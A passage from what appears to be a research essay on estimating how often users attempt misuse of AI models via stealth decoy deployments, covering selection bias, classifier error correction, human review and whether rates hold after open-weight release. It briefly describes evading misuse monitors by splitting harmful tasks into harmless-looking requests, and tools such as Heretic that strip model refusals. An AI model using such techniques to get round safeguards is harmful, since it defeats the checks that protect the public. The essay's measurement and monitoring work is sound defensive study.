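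The trials are short, too. Zhipu, Z.ai and Xiaomi revealed their models after five, six and seven days, whereas Permiso's decoy stayed quiet for about six weeks. Someone who attempts misuse on one random day a month has about a one in five chance of doing so during a six-day trial. A developer could run the trial for longer, but that would give outsiders more time to identify the model, and providing free computing on the scale of Ox Alpha is expensive.

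The platform's privacy rules limit what the developer can learn about who sent the requests. An identifier may stand for one person or for an application with thousands of customers, because the contract also covers users' customers. OpenRouter can also suspend an account for breaking its rules, so a persistent misuser may disappear from the log for reasons unrelated to the model. A person who tried Ox Alpha through both OpenRouter and OpenCode would count as two users unless the services share identifiers.

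## Who comes to a decoy, and who stays away

A stealth trial on OpenRouter mostly attracts programmers, who may differ a good deal from the people who later run the weights. A mismatch like this causes selection bias, the error that arises when the people observed differ from the people the estimate is about. For a misuse rate, the most important difference is whether misusers are more or less likely than other people to use the decoy.

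### How arrival changes the rate

Let p be the share of misusers in the target population, and let misusers be k times as likely as other people to arrive at the decoy. If an ordinary person arrives with probability a, a misuser arrives with probability ka. From a population of N people, the decoy then receives kapN misusers and a(1 − p)N others. The a and the N cancel, which leaves:

observed share = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

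When k is 1, the observed share equals p. Suppose p is 0.1%, or one misuser per thousand people. If misusers are ten times as likely as others to come to the decoy, the observed share is about 1%. If they are a tenth as likely, it is about 0.01%. Two developers could therefore study the same population with perfect classifiers and publish estimates that differ by a factor of 100. Larger samples would narrow the error bars but would not correct this bias.

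Solving the formula for the true rate gives p = s / (s + k(1 − s)), where s is the observed share. A decoy that records 1% is consistent with a true rate of 0.1% if k is 10, and with a true rate of about 9% if k is 0.1. The developer can't determine which is right from the log, because it contains nothing about the people who stayed away.

Several influences determine k, and they can offset each other. If not requiring an account makes misusers five times as likely to come, but fear of logging keeps four in five of them away, k is 1 and the estimate is right by luck. k also varies with the kind of misuse. A decoy may attract people who want forbidden erotica but put off people who write malware, so a single correction for all misuse would be wrong for most of it.

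### Whom WildChat attracted

The best public evidence on who uses a free, anonymous chatbot comes from WildChat. From April 2023, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through chat pages on Hugging Face. Users needed no account but had to agree twice that the researchers could collect and publish their conversations. A decoy could also attract users by offering free access without an account. The first full release contains more than a million conversations with over 2.5 million turns, and an expanded version covers about 4.8 million conversations up to summer 2025.

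WildChat's creators ran two automatic classifiers on the users' messages. Detoxify, an open-source tool, flagged about 8% of them as toxic, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 6%. About 10% were flagged by at least one tool, but fewer than 4% were flagged by both. The share is higher for whole conversations, which contain several messages and the chatbot's replies. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) reports that 17% of the 573,453 English conversations in the first release contain at least one flagged turn. Most researchers who use the expanded version work with a public edition that leaves out the toxic conversations. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) counts 3.2 million conversations in that edition, so the filter seems to have removed about a third.

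These figures are high, but they aren't misuse rates, because the tools also flag insults and ordinary erotica. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) pooled 2.2 million conversations from six collections, including WildChat, and classed the user's side as toxic in about 5% of them.

Who uses a decoy depends partly on where the developer advertises it, what it charges and whether it asks for a name. WildChat's service was unusual in all three respects. WildChat speculates that its users are more technically skilled than average, because Hugging Face is a site for people who work with AI models. Gupta and colleagues add that a free service with no login and looser usage limits may have attracted people with less money, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to push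 the model towards explicit or prohibited content. Only the last group would clearly raise the misuse rate. The others, who came because they lacked an alternative, may have lowered it.

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) suggests that people may have used WildChat to hide what they were doing, since a jailbreak attempt made through someone else's service was less likely to get their own IP address banned by OpenAI. If so, k was above 1 for the kinds of use that OpenAI punishes. This is a plausible guess, but nobody asked the users why they came, and the data don't show how large any effect was.

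Language also affects who uses a decoy. About half of the first release is in English, and most studies of it discard the rest because their tools work best on English text. A developer that builds an English page and advertises it on English-language sites would exclude much of the non-English use before collecting any data. If people who run scams in Vietnamese or Russian will download the weights but never see the advertisement, the decoy will miss them, and careful analysis of its logs won't fix that.

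### Comparisons with other logs

To learn how unusual WildChat's users are, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared them with about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Bing Copilot, the chatbot Microsoft attached to its search engine. They divided both groups by how many days each person used the service. Among people active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5% of use on WildChat and 5.1% on Copilot, while creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. Copilot's occasional users asked more about travel, shopping and home repairs.

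WildChat's users as a whole most resembled Copilot's most active users, though their mix of purposes was still somewhat different. On a scale where zero means two groups have the same mix, WildChat was 0.26 from Copilot's most active users and 0.34 from its least active. Hicke and Tomlinson conclude that WildChat does not represent typical use of AI.

Their comparison covers tasks but not misuse, because they used the edition of WildChat without the toxic conversations. They classed 0.4% of use by WildChat's occasional users as pornographic, slightly less than the 0.6% on Copilot. Gupta and colleagues, who kept the toxic conversations, found explicit material in 10% of the English conversations in the first release. The definitions and units differ, but the removal of toxic conversations probably explains most of the gap between 0.4% and 10%. Estimating k for WildChat would require applying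 one classifier to complete logs from both services, and no such comparison appears to be public.

Other collections show that what attracts people to a model changes what they ask it. Visitors to Chatbot Arena put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) describes the conversations there as shorter than WildChat's, with more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, because people came to test models rather than to get work done. According to *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), these visitors tend to send their adversarial and explicit prompts early. Stealth models probably also attract people who are curious to test them.

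*ShareChat* (2025) has the opposite bias. It consists of conversations that people chose to share through public links. According to the paper, users probably shared mostly what they considered appropriate or valuable, so misuse such as attempted fraud is likely underrepresented.

The lure does not fully determine what visitors do, however. Two of the collections that Creo and colleagues studied come from events at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where one would expect attacks. They read a sample of these conversations and of others that users had posted on a sharing site, and most were general-knowledge questions or tests of what the model could do. The researchers suggest that some of the tests may have been preparation for an attack, so the true share of attackers is hard to estimate even among hackers.

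### Programs and heavy users

Most visitors to Ollure and to Vectoral's decoys were scanning programs. A chat page is less exposed to scanners, but WildChat shows that a free model attracts another kind of automated traffic. Hicke and Tomlinson searched the public edition of the expanded WildChat for templates, defined as 500-character openings shared by at least 100 conversations. Templated conversations made up 39% of the data, and the ten most common templates made up over 15%. People had connected the chatbot to their own software to label text, write film summaries and check job advertisements.

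The largest template accounts for 200,698 conversations, or 6.3% of the total. It describes the model as an AI named Zexy, chatting in a group for players of the game Blockman Go. Potts and Sudhof think someone was running an online agent and using WildChat to get its answers for free. All of these conversations in their sample date from April to July 2025, and they made a modest rise in unskilled users during those months look sharp.

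This operator was harmless. If the same person had used the service to write scam messages, their program alone would have added about six percentage points to the misuse rate per conversation but barely changed the rate per person. Potts and Sudhof see no single right answer on whether to keep such blocks, since they are real use but may not recur. For a misuse estimate, it seems best to publish the rate both with and without them. Hicke and Tomlinson dropped everything from September 2024 onwards, which removed most of the templates but also a good deal of normal conversation.

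A few heavy users can distort the totals almost as much as programs can. Gupta and colleagues found that 2% of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Fiction made up 34% of all English conversations, but only 7.1% when they counted one conversation per user. Mireshghallah and colleagues similarly found that story writing was the most common task in a plain random sample of WildChat, but not when they took one conversation per internet address.

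Counting people instead of conversations stops heavy users from dominating the total, but it doesn't make light users more likely to appear. If all misusers used chatbots daily and everyone else used them once a month, timing alone would raise k above 4 in a seven-day trial.

### People who recognise or avoid decoys

Capable intruders have tools for spotting decoy servers, or honeypots. Srinivasa, Pedersen and Vasilomanolakis scanned 2.9 billion internet addresses and identified 21,855 honeypots in *Gotta catch 'em all* (2021). Simple honeypots are especially easy to recognise because, according to *What are Attackers after on IoT Devices?* (2021), they always lack some feature of the real system or have one that a real system never would.

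An intruder doesn't even have to do the scanning. Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, scores addresses by how likely they are to be honeypots. *WiP* (2024), a paper on combining several layers of deception, cites a test on decoys that imitated industrial control systems. About 70% of the addresses that Shodan scored as probable honeypots were honeypots. An intruder who avoids every such address will therefore miss some genuine targets, but that matters little when there are thousands more.

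These tricks for detecting a fake don't work on a stealth model, because the model is real. But a careful person can use an older open model and wait for the new weights. For such people k is close to zero, and because they are cautious, they likely include some of the most capable misusers.

Misusers careful enough to avoid a decoy may well be too rare to matter for the misuse rate. If ten misusers in a thousand stay away, the estimate falls by about 1% of its value, which is much less than the error from most classifiers. Their absence could matter more when the developer uses the rate to estimate harm, because those ten may do more damage than the other 990 together.

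### Reweighting by known traits

The standard way to correct a skewed sample is to give more weight to underrepresented groups. In a hypothetical example, programmers make up 80% of a decoy's users but only 30% of the target population. Their misuse rate is 0.5%, and everyone else's is 2%, so the decoy records 0.8% overall. Weighting the groups by their shares of the target population raises the estimate to 1.55%.

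This works if the programmers who came to the decoy are like those who stayed away, and if the same is true of every other group of users. The developer also has to know the make-up of the target population, but no one keeps a register of the people who run downloaded models.

In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) tested how much of the difference between collections of conversations known traits capture. They trained a classifier to tell which collection a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. They compared pairs drawn from WildChat, the Chatbot Arena data and ShareGPT, a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations. The classifier was right 79% to 86% of the time, depending on the pair, compared with 50% for guessing. They then selected subsets matched on topic, user goals, how later messages followed from earlier ones,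 and length. Accuracy fell by only three to six percentage points.

So the people or the habits behind these collections differ in ways that the usual categories miss. That is a good reason not to assume two groups are alike because they have been matched on a few traits. But the study did not measure misuse, and some of the remaining difference may lie in harmless things like phrasing, so it doesn't prove that a reweighted misuse rate would be wrong.

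Suh and Chang also tried the reverse, matching collections on the classifier's own scores, and most of the differences in topic and purpose disappeared as well. This suggests the developer could reweight better by training a classifier to distinguish the decoy's conversations from those of the target population, then giving more weight to decoy conversations that resemble the target. But training the classifier requires a sample of what people type into downloaded models, and a developer that had a representative sample would not need the decoy.

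Reweighting cannot recover a group that is entirely absent from the decoy's sample, because it only changes how much each person in the sample counts. If a target population of 100,000 includes 100 misusers, and 40 of them never use a hosted model, a decoy that attracts everyone else will record 60 misusers and a rate of 0.06% instead of 0.1%. The developer could correct this by multiplying the 60 by five thirds, but only if it already knew about the other 40, because the log would look the same whether 0, 40 or 400 misusers had stayed away.

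### Several lures and capture–recapture

A developer can learn something about k by running several decoys with different appeal, which should differ in only one feature at a time. For example, two pages that differ only in whether they require an account would show how much anonymity changes who comes and what they ask.

If several decoys give very different misuse rates, the developer knows that at least some of them are badly biased. But similar rates could still all be too low, because every decoy runs on a computer its users don't control, and people who refuse to use such services are missing from all of them.

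Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two decoys' visitors to estimate how many people visited neither. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking and releasing one catch, then checking how many fish in the next catch carry marks. With two decoys, the estimated total is the number of people who visited the first, times the number who visited the second, divided by the number who visited both. The figures below are invented.

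| | Decoy A | Decoy B | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 200 | 150 | 30 | 1,000 |
| Other people | 20,000 | 15,000 | 600 | 500,000 |

Decoy A alone gives a misuse rate of about 1%, while the estimated totals give 0.2%. The totals can also be used to estimate k. Decoy A attracted 20% of the misusers but only 4% of the other people, so misusers were five times as likely to arrive.

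The method assumes that visiting one decoy makes a person neither more nor less likely to visit the other. But someone who collects free models will probably find both, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. If a misuser appears under a different identifier at each decoy, the overlap is too small and the estimate too large. The estimate also leaves out people who avoid all decoys, because it covers only those who had some chance of being caught.

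Estimates of the share of flooding attacks that decoys detect can differ widely. In one type of flooding attack, the attacker sends small requests to badly configured servers, which then flood the victim with large replies. Researchers run honeypots that pose as such servers. *The Far Side of DNS Amplification* (2021) cites a capture–recapture estimate that one honeypot platform saw between 85.1% and 96.6% of the attacks that abuse DNS, the internet's address book. *DDoS Never Dies?* (2021) compared a different honeypot network with traffic at an internet exchange, a point where many networks connect, and found that the honeypots had seen only 8.18% of the attacks observed there.

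The two results are compatible because they concern different honeypots and different sets of attacks. But the researchers found the low figure only because they also had data from the exchange, which did not depend on honeypots. The exchange data was also incomplete. It included less than 1% of the victims in the honeypot records, probably because the researchers counted only large attacks. For chatbot misuse, a developer has no equivalent of the exchange, because conversations with a downloaded model need not cross any network.

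### Random invitations and bounds

A developer that already runs a chatbot can choose some of its users at random and offer them the unreleased model. This removes the lure almost entirely. The developer also knows whom it invited, so it can check whether the people who declined had behaved differently in the past from those who accepted. Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users changed their habits very little over six months, which gives some reason to trust such a check.

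However, the same study found that Copilot's users as a group did change, mainly because newcomers had different habits from earlier users. An open release would also bring newcomers, whom a sample of existing customers cannot include. Such a sample also leaves out people whose accounts the company has already closed for misuse, who are among the most likely to want a model that nobody can take away.

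People can also refuse an invitation. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) asked participants to upload their entire chat histories. It warns that those who agreed may use AI more than the public does and be more comfortable sharing such data, and that some may have left conversations out. Someone with an incriminating history has an obvious reason to decline. A developer could avoid refusals by silently switching a random group of users to the new model, but it would then be testing them without their agreement. Random selection still seems the most reliable of these remedies for a developer with a large chatbot of its own, provided the developer describes the result as a rate among its customers.

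The last option is to publish a range instead of a single estimate. Suppose a decoy records a misuse rate of 0.5% and the developer believes k is between 0.2 and 10. The true rate among people who might visit a hosted service is then between 0.05% and 2.5%. If 5% of the target population would never visit one, the decoy provides no information about them, and anywhere from none to all of them could be misusers. Including them widens the range to between 0.05% and 7.4%.

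The upper end is far too pessimistic because it assumes that every privacy-minded person is a criminal, but ruling it out takes evidence from outside the decoy. The range for k also depends on judgement unless experiments with several lures support it. A wide range can still settle the release decision if the developer would make the same choice at both ends. If the choice would change somewhere within the range, a longer trial with the same lure will not settle it.

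## Turning the logs into a misuse rate

After a trial, the developer needs to work out from the request log what share of people attempted misuse. Suppose a developer runs a stealth model for two weeks and collects 600,000 requests from 12,000 identifiers. The developer doesn't yet know that one in a thousand of the people behind those identifiers tried to misuse the model.

### From requests to people

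The developer first removes automated traffic. Typical signs are requests that only check whether the model works, thousands of prompts with the same opening, and activity at regular intervals day and night. If 2,000 identifiers turn out to be programs, that leaves 10,000 people and 300,000 requests, or 30 per person. The developer should still label the removed traffic and report it separately, since some of the programs may be writing scam messages. It also has to remove requests from its own staff and any hired testers, whose job may be to send harmful prompts.

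Next, the developer groups the requests by person. Since identifiers don't match people exactly, it can set aside identifiers that clearly belong to applications with many customers, merge those that seem to belong to the same person, and see how much the rate changes.

A rate per person also needs a stated period, because the longer the trial lasts, the more people will have attempted misuse at least once. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These figures are about distress rather than misuse, but both are hard to measure because they are so rare. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such events can change the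 reported numbers considerably.

### What counts as an attempt

The developer should define misuse in writing before anyone reads the log, because the way cases are counted can greatly change the measured rate. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) tests a filter that can pass a message, block it or refer it to a person. In one run, the false-positive rate was 11.70% or 1.51%, and the share of attacks caught was 94.77% or 0.80%, depending on how the referrals were counted. A developer hoping to release a model has an interest in a low misuse rate, so it shouldn't choose the counting rule after seeing the results.

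A developer can count what users attempted or what the model produced. Creo and colleagues define a jailbreak as any conversation that leads to harmful content, whatever the user intended, because intent is hard to measure reliably. In their pooled collection, both the user's and the model's messages were toxic in 1.6% of conversations, and in another 3.3%, only the user's were. If a developer counted only the first group, its misuse rate would fall whenever it trained the model to refuse more, even if people kept asking for the same things. After an open release, users can remove the refusals, so the developer needs to count attempts.

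But counting attempts means judging intent. The codebook in *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) defines a request as malicious if it has a harmful purpose given all the available context, even if it looks innocent. This is closer to what a developer wants, but a log often contains too little context to judge this. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for common scam techniques to find out whether their parents have been scammed, but a person planning a scam could send the same message.

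Security work is especially hard to classify, because testers do the same things attackers do. In *ADR* (2026), analysts reviewed the alerts from a system that monitors AI agents in a company. They judged 34% to be real problems and 49% to be false alarms. The remaining 17% were correct detections of activity that wasn't malicious, mostly by the company's own security testers. These analysts could find out who a user was and what their job involved. The operator of a decoy has only a coded identifier and whatever the user says about themselves, which may be a lie.

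A middle category seems best for requests that fit both a harmful and an innocent purpose. If reviewers find that ten of 10,000 users clearly sought help with harm and another 40 might have, the developer can report a rate between 0.1% and 0.5%. A named target, repeated attempts after refusals or a question about avoiding the police can justify moving someone from the middle category to the harmful one. Without such evidence, reporting a single figure would hide the fact that the developer was guessing.

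People can also split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that a standard safety classifier could barely distinguish such requests from ordinary ones when it assessed each one separately. Assessing a user's requests together worked better, but only if the operator could trace them all to the same user. OpenAI describes a similar difficulty in detecting self-harm and threats to others, because the signs may be spread over many messages. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that Anthropic put a tool for this problem into public testing in November.

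Reviewers of a decoy's logs should label each person's whole history rather than separate prompts. Mistakes in grouping then matter more, because splitting one person's requests between two identifiers can hide the plan that connects them. If someone sends half of a task to the decoy and half to another company's model, the developer's log will probably never show what they were doing.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

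Few developers could afford to have people read 300,000 requests, so a classifier has to sort them first. Suppose it catches 90% of misusers (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99% of harmless users (its specificity). Of the 10,000 people in the log, ten are misusers, and the classifier flags nine of them. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 others, or about 100 people. That makes about 109 flagged people, or 1.09% of the log, of whom only about 8% are misusers. Reporting 1.09% as the misuse rate would overstate the true rate of 0.1% about elevenfold.

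The standard correction starts from the fact that the flagged share, or apparent rate, consists of the misusers the classifier catches and the harmless people it wrongly flags:

apparent rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula the same way and credits a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. In the example, the numerator is 0.01089 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.00089, and the denominator is 0.90 + 0.99 − 1 = 0.89. Their ratio is 0.001, or 0.1%, which is the true rate.

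This works only because the example supplies the exact specificity. A developer has to estimate it, and a tiny error is enough to ruin the result:

| Assumed specificity (true value 99%) | Corrected misuse rate (true value 0.1%) |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | Slightly below zero |
| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.21% |
| 99.5% | 0.66% |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point either doubles the estimate or reduces it to zero. Sensitivity matters far less here. If the developer assumed a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would be 0.11%.

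To measure a specificity of 99% to within a tenth of a point, the developer would need about 38,000 harmless users whose labels it could trust. Researchers often use far fewer examples. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to a model that compares comments from scientific reviewers, estimates specificity from 94 pairs of comments, of which the model got 91 right. With so few examples, the true specificity could be anywhere between about 91% and 99%. When the apparent rate is so low that the formula gives a negative answer, the paper sets the estimate to zero. If misuse were rare, a developer that did this would often report zero when its classifier couldn't distinguish the true rate from zero.

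Even if the developer knows the specificity exactly, chance variation makes the corrected rate imprecise. Among 10,000 users, the classifier will wrongly flag about 100 harmless people, give or take 20, and only ten users are misusers. The 95% interval for the corrected rate therefore runs from below zero to about 0.33%. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) reports a similar problem in an experiment with language models. After correction, the difference between two test conditions could have been anywhere from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points, so the paper concludes that the correction could not support a headline result.

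The formula also becomes unstable when the classifier is hardly better than guessing. Its sensitivity and specificity then add up to little more than 1, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), this can make the interval much wider.

Low sensitivity can also leave the classifier flagging almost nobody, and no formula can recover a true rate from zero flags. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge that checked transaction agents for defects caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns, and in one case it flagged nothing. The paper also warns against measuring sensitivity in one unit and applying it to a rate in another. The same mistake is possible with specificity. If a classifier correctly passes 99.9% of harmless requests and its mistakes are independent, it will still flag about 3% of harmless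 people who each send 30 requests. A developer that wants a rate per person therefore has to measure both sensitivity and specificity per person.

The correction is more useful for comparing two decoys. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models for drug discovery, shows that if two samples have the same error rates, subtracting one apparent rate from the other cancels the false-positive term. Suppose the true misuse rate is 0.3% in a decoy that hides the logging and 0.1% in one that discloses it. With the same classifier as before, the apparent rates are 1.27% and 1.09%. Dividing their difference by 0.89 gives the true difference of 0.2 percentage points, and the developer doesn't need to know how many flags were false. The ratio of the apparent rates would be misleading, because misuse is three times as common in the first decoy but would look only 16% more common. The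 developer would also need a lot of users to distinguish such a small difference from chance.

### How well current classifiers do

The 99% specificity in the example is realistic for a broad classifier. Anthropic has its models assess their own conversations for signs of misuse right after answering. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) reports that on Claude Fable 5 this method catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier marks as potentially harmful, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If those were its true error rates and one conversation in a thousand involved misuse, about 7% of the conversations it flagged would involve misuse. But the 78% only measures agreement with another classifier. The paper also reports that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, which is a good reason not to treat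 any one classifier's labels as the truth.

Classifiers for a narrow subject can do much better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes filters for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In December 2025, the newest version flagged 0.05% of the real queries it saw. Even if every flag were a false alarm, the filter would have wrongly flagged only about 0.05% of harmless queries, so its specificity was at least about 99.95%. But real attempts to build such weapons are presumably much rarer than misuse in general. If one query in 100,000 were a real attempt and the filter caught 90% of these, real attempts would make up less than 2% of its flags.

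Cunningham and colleagues give rates between 0.036% and 0.073% for three related systems and cite 0.38% for an earlier one. The tenfold gap between the highest and lowest rates probably reflects differences in the filters more than in the users. Companies also deliberately let some filters flag harmless requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a larger "safety margin" than earlier models, so its filter blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic later redefined what its biology classifier should catch and retrained it to flag far fewer harmless requests. A chart of flags would have shown a drop in "misuse" even if users' behavior had not changed.

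The errors also affect some groups of users more than others. In April 2026, SC Media reported complaints that Claude Opus 4.7 flagged cybersecurity teaching material and ordinary work in structural biology. Stealth models attract many programmers, so a classifier may have lower specificity on a decoy's users than on the general traffic where its maker tested it. The developer should therefore measure the error rates on a sample from the decoy's own log.

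Benchmark results are even less suitable for this purpose. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) points out that misuse is rare in the real world but not in a benchmark designed to study it. The paper compares monitors by how much misuse each one catches while wrongly flagging less than 10% of harmless cases. This is a fair way to rank monitors, but in the example log a 10% false-positive rate would mean flagging about 1,000 harmless people to find at most ten misusers.

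### Human review

Reviewers can solve most of the specificity problem by reading the history of every user the classifier flagged. In the example, they would read 109 histories and, if they made no mistakes, find the nine misusers among them. The classifier's false alarms would then only add reading time. But reviewers cannot learn from flagged histories alone how many misusers the classifier missed. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which tests detectors of psychological risk in chatbot conversations, has this limitation. People checked every flag and found that between 66% and 97% were correct, depending on the detector. The paper states that it cannot estimate how many cases the detectors missed, or how common such cases are, without a representative sample of all responses.

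The developer therefore has to include people whom the classifier did not flag. Since most of them are harmless, it makes sense to divide them by the classifier's score and review a larger share of the suspicious ones. This is called stratified sampling. For each group, the developer multiplies the share of misusers in the reviewed sample by the size of the group. The totals for the example might look like this:

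| Group | Users | Reviewed | Misusers found | Estimated misusers in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 109 | 109 | 9 | 9 |
| Not flagged, highest scores | 891 | 891 | 1 | 1 |
| Not flagged, all others | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0, but up to about 27 |

The estimate of ten misusers is correct. But finding no misusers among 1,000 people is still compatible with a misuse rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean 27 misusers in the last group. After reading 2,000 histories, the developer can say only that between 0.1% and about 0.4% of the people in the log attempted misuse. Most of this uncertainty comes from people the classifier rates as harmless, including anyone who split up a task successfully.

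Reviewers' mistakes matter most in the last group. Each person reviewed there represents nine people, so wrongly labelling one person a misuser would raise the estimate from ten misusers to 19. Whenever a reviewer finds a misuser in this group, a second reviewer should check the case without knowing the first verdict. Reviewers also shouldn't know whom the classifier flagged, because that could influence their judgement.

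In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an automated grader and a human labeller disagreed about 84 responses that might have been jailbroken. Reviewers who relabelled these without seeing either verdict changed 18 of the 84 human labels. This check was useful, but because it covered only disagreements, it could only make the grader look better and could not catch mistakes that the grader and the human shared. A developer should also have people relabel a random sample of the cases on which the reviewer and the classifier agreed.

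It should then publish how well the reviewers agreed, choosing the measure carefully if misuse is rare. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 histories and each finds ten misusers, but only five are on both lists. They agree on 99% of the histories, mainly because nearly all of them are obviously harmless. Kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, is only about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In *Membrane* (2026), three raters judged whether answering each of 100 requests would cause real harm. Their kappa was 0.56 when borderline ratings were counted as harmful, although the requests were meant to be harmless and no majority called any of them harmful. For a misuse estimate, the most informative figure is probably the share of one reviewer's misusers that a second reviewer also labels as misusers.

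### Sample size and the rule of three

Even with perfect labels, the estimated misuse rate would be uncertain if the trial included few misusers, because chance affects how many turn up. If a trial with 10,000 users finds ten misusers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. To estimate a rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value, the developer would need about 100 misusers, and therefore about 100,000 users.

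Counting requests instead of people does not solve this problem. Suppose the ten misusers each send 40 harmful requests. Then 400 of the 300,000 requests, or 0.13%, are harmful. If the developer treats every request as independent, the 95% interval runs from 0.12% to 0.15%, which is too narrow. The 400 requests depend on the decisions of only ten people, so the interval should be about six times as wide.

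A simple remedy is to resample whole users. A computer draws 10,000 users from the log at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the rate from all of their requests. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* uses this method with scientific papers in place of users. In each of its 10,000 rounds, it also draws new values for the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, so the interval includes the uncertainty about those too.

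If a trial finds no misuse, the developer can still calculate an upper bound on the misuse rate. When the true rate is p, the chance of finding no misusers among n independent users is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 10,000 users and no misuse, the 95% upper bound is 0.03%. If the true rate were that high and carried over to the released model, a million users would include 300 misusers. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, the trial would need 300,000 users with no misuse.

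The rule assumes that the developer would recognise any misuser in the log. If its labelling catches only half of them, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Since n is the number of people, not requests, a million requests from 10,000 users give a bound of 0.03% if the labelling catches every misuser, or 0.06% if it catches half.

Anthropic has published an example of a large log with almost no apparent misuse. From May 2025 to April 2026, its bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company later reviewed about 133 million exchanges from roughly 50,000 people. A Claude model checked every message the contractors sent and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came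 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmful or a legitimate purpose.

If Anthropic had counted every flag as misuse, most of its count would have come from its own staff and testers. Applying the rule of three to 50,000 people gives an upper bound on the misuse rate of 0.006%, or three people. But this holds only if the Claude model missed no one, and The Next Web mentions no human review of the transcripts the model did not flag. If the model flagged one misuser in five, the bound would be 0.03%, or 15 people.

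## Whether the measured rate holds after open release

A developer calculates the misuse rate from its logs, which cover only the people who used the decoy during the trial. Carry-over is how well that rate holds among the people who later run the weights themselves. If the measured rate is 0.1% and the true rate after release is 0.3%, the estimate was too low by a factor of three. No developer appears to have published a comparison of the two rates.

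The rate can change because the same kind of people behave differently once they run the model themselves, or because different people use it. A simple formula separates these effects:

rate after release = w × b × d + (1 − w) × n

Here d is the misuse rate measured in the decoy deployment, and w is the share of later users who resemble the decoy's users. b is the factor by which misuse in that group rises or falls after release, and n is the misuse rate among everyone else.

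Suppose the decoy measures a misuse rate of 0.1%. After open release, the rate doubles among people like the decoy's users, who now make up a fifth of all users. If the newcomers' misuse rate is 0.05%, the overall rate is 0.08%, slightly lower than in the decoy. If the newcomers' rate is 0.3%, the overall rate is 0.28%. So a developer that knew exactly how the decoy's users behave when nobody is watching could still get the overall rate wrong, because it also depends on who the newcomers are.

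### What changes on release

The directions in this table are judgements, since nobody has measured most of these effects for AI models.

| Change after release | Share of people who attempt misuse | How often attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|
| The developer can't see requests or close accounts | Probably up | Up |
| Users can remove refusals | Slightly up | Up |
| Users can retrain the model in private | Little change | Up |
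| Users can connect any tools they like | Little change | Up |
| Users have to pay for computing | Probably down | Down, if they run smaller or compressed versions |
| A different public uses the model | Up or down | Up or down |
| Criminals have time to build services on the model | Up, if the count includes their customers | Up |

Removing refusals is now easy. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models* (2026) reports that researchers could defeat the safeguards of all 21 popular open models they tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) expects many users to lack the skill or the incentive to do this. But according to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a free tool called Heretic reduced the job to a single typed command in late 2025, so skill matters less than it did. People published about 89 new uncensored models a month on Hugging Face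 before Heretic and about 338 a month afterwards. Most users don't need a tool, because they can download a model that someone else has already altered.

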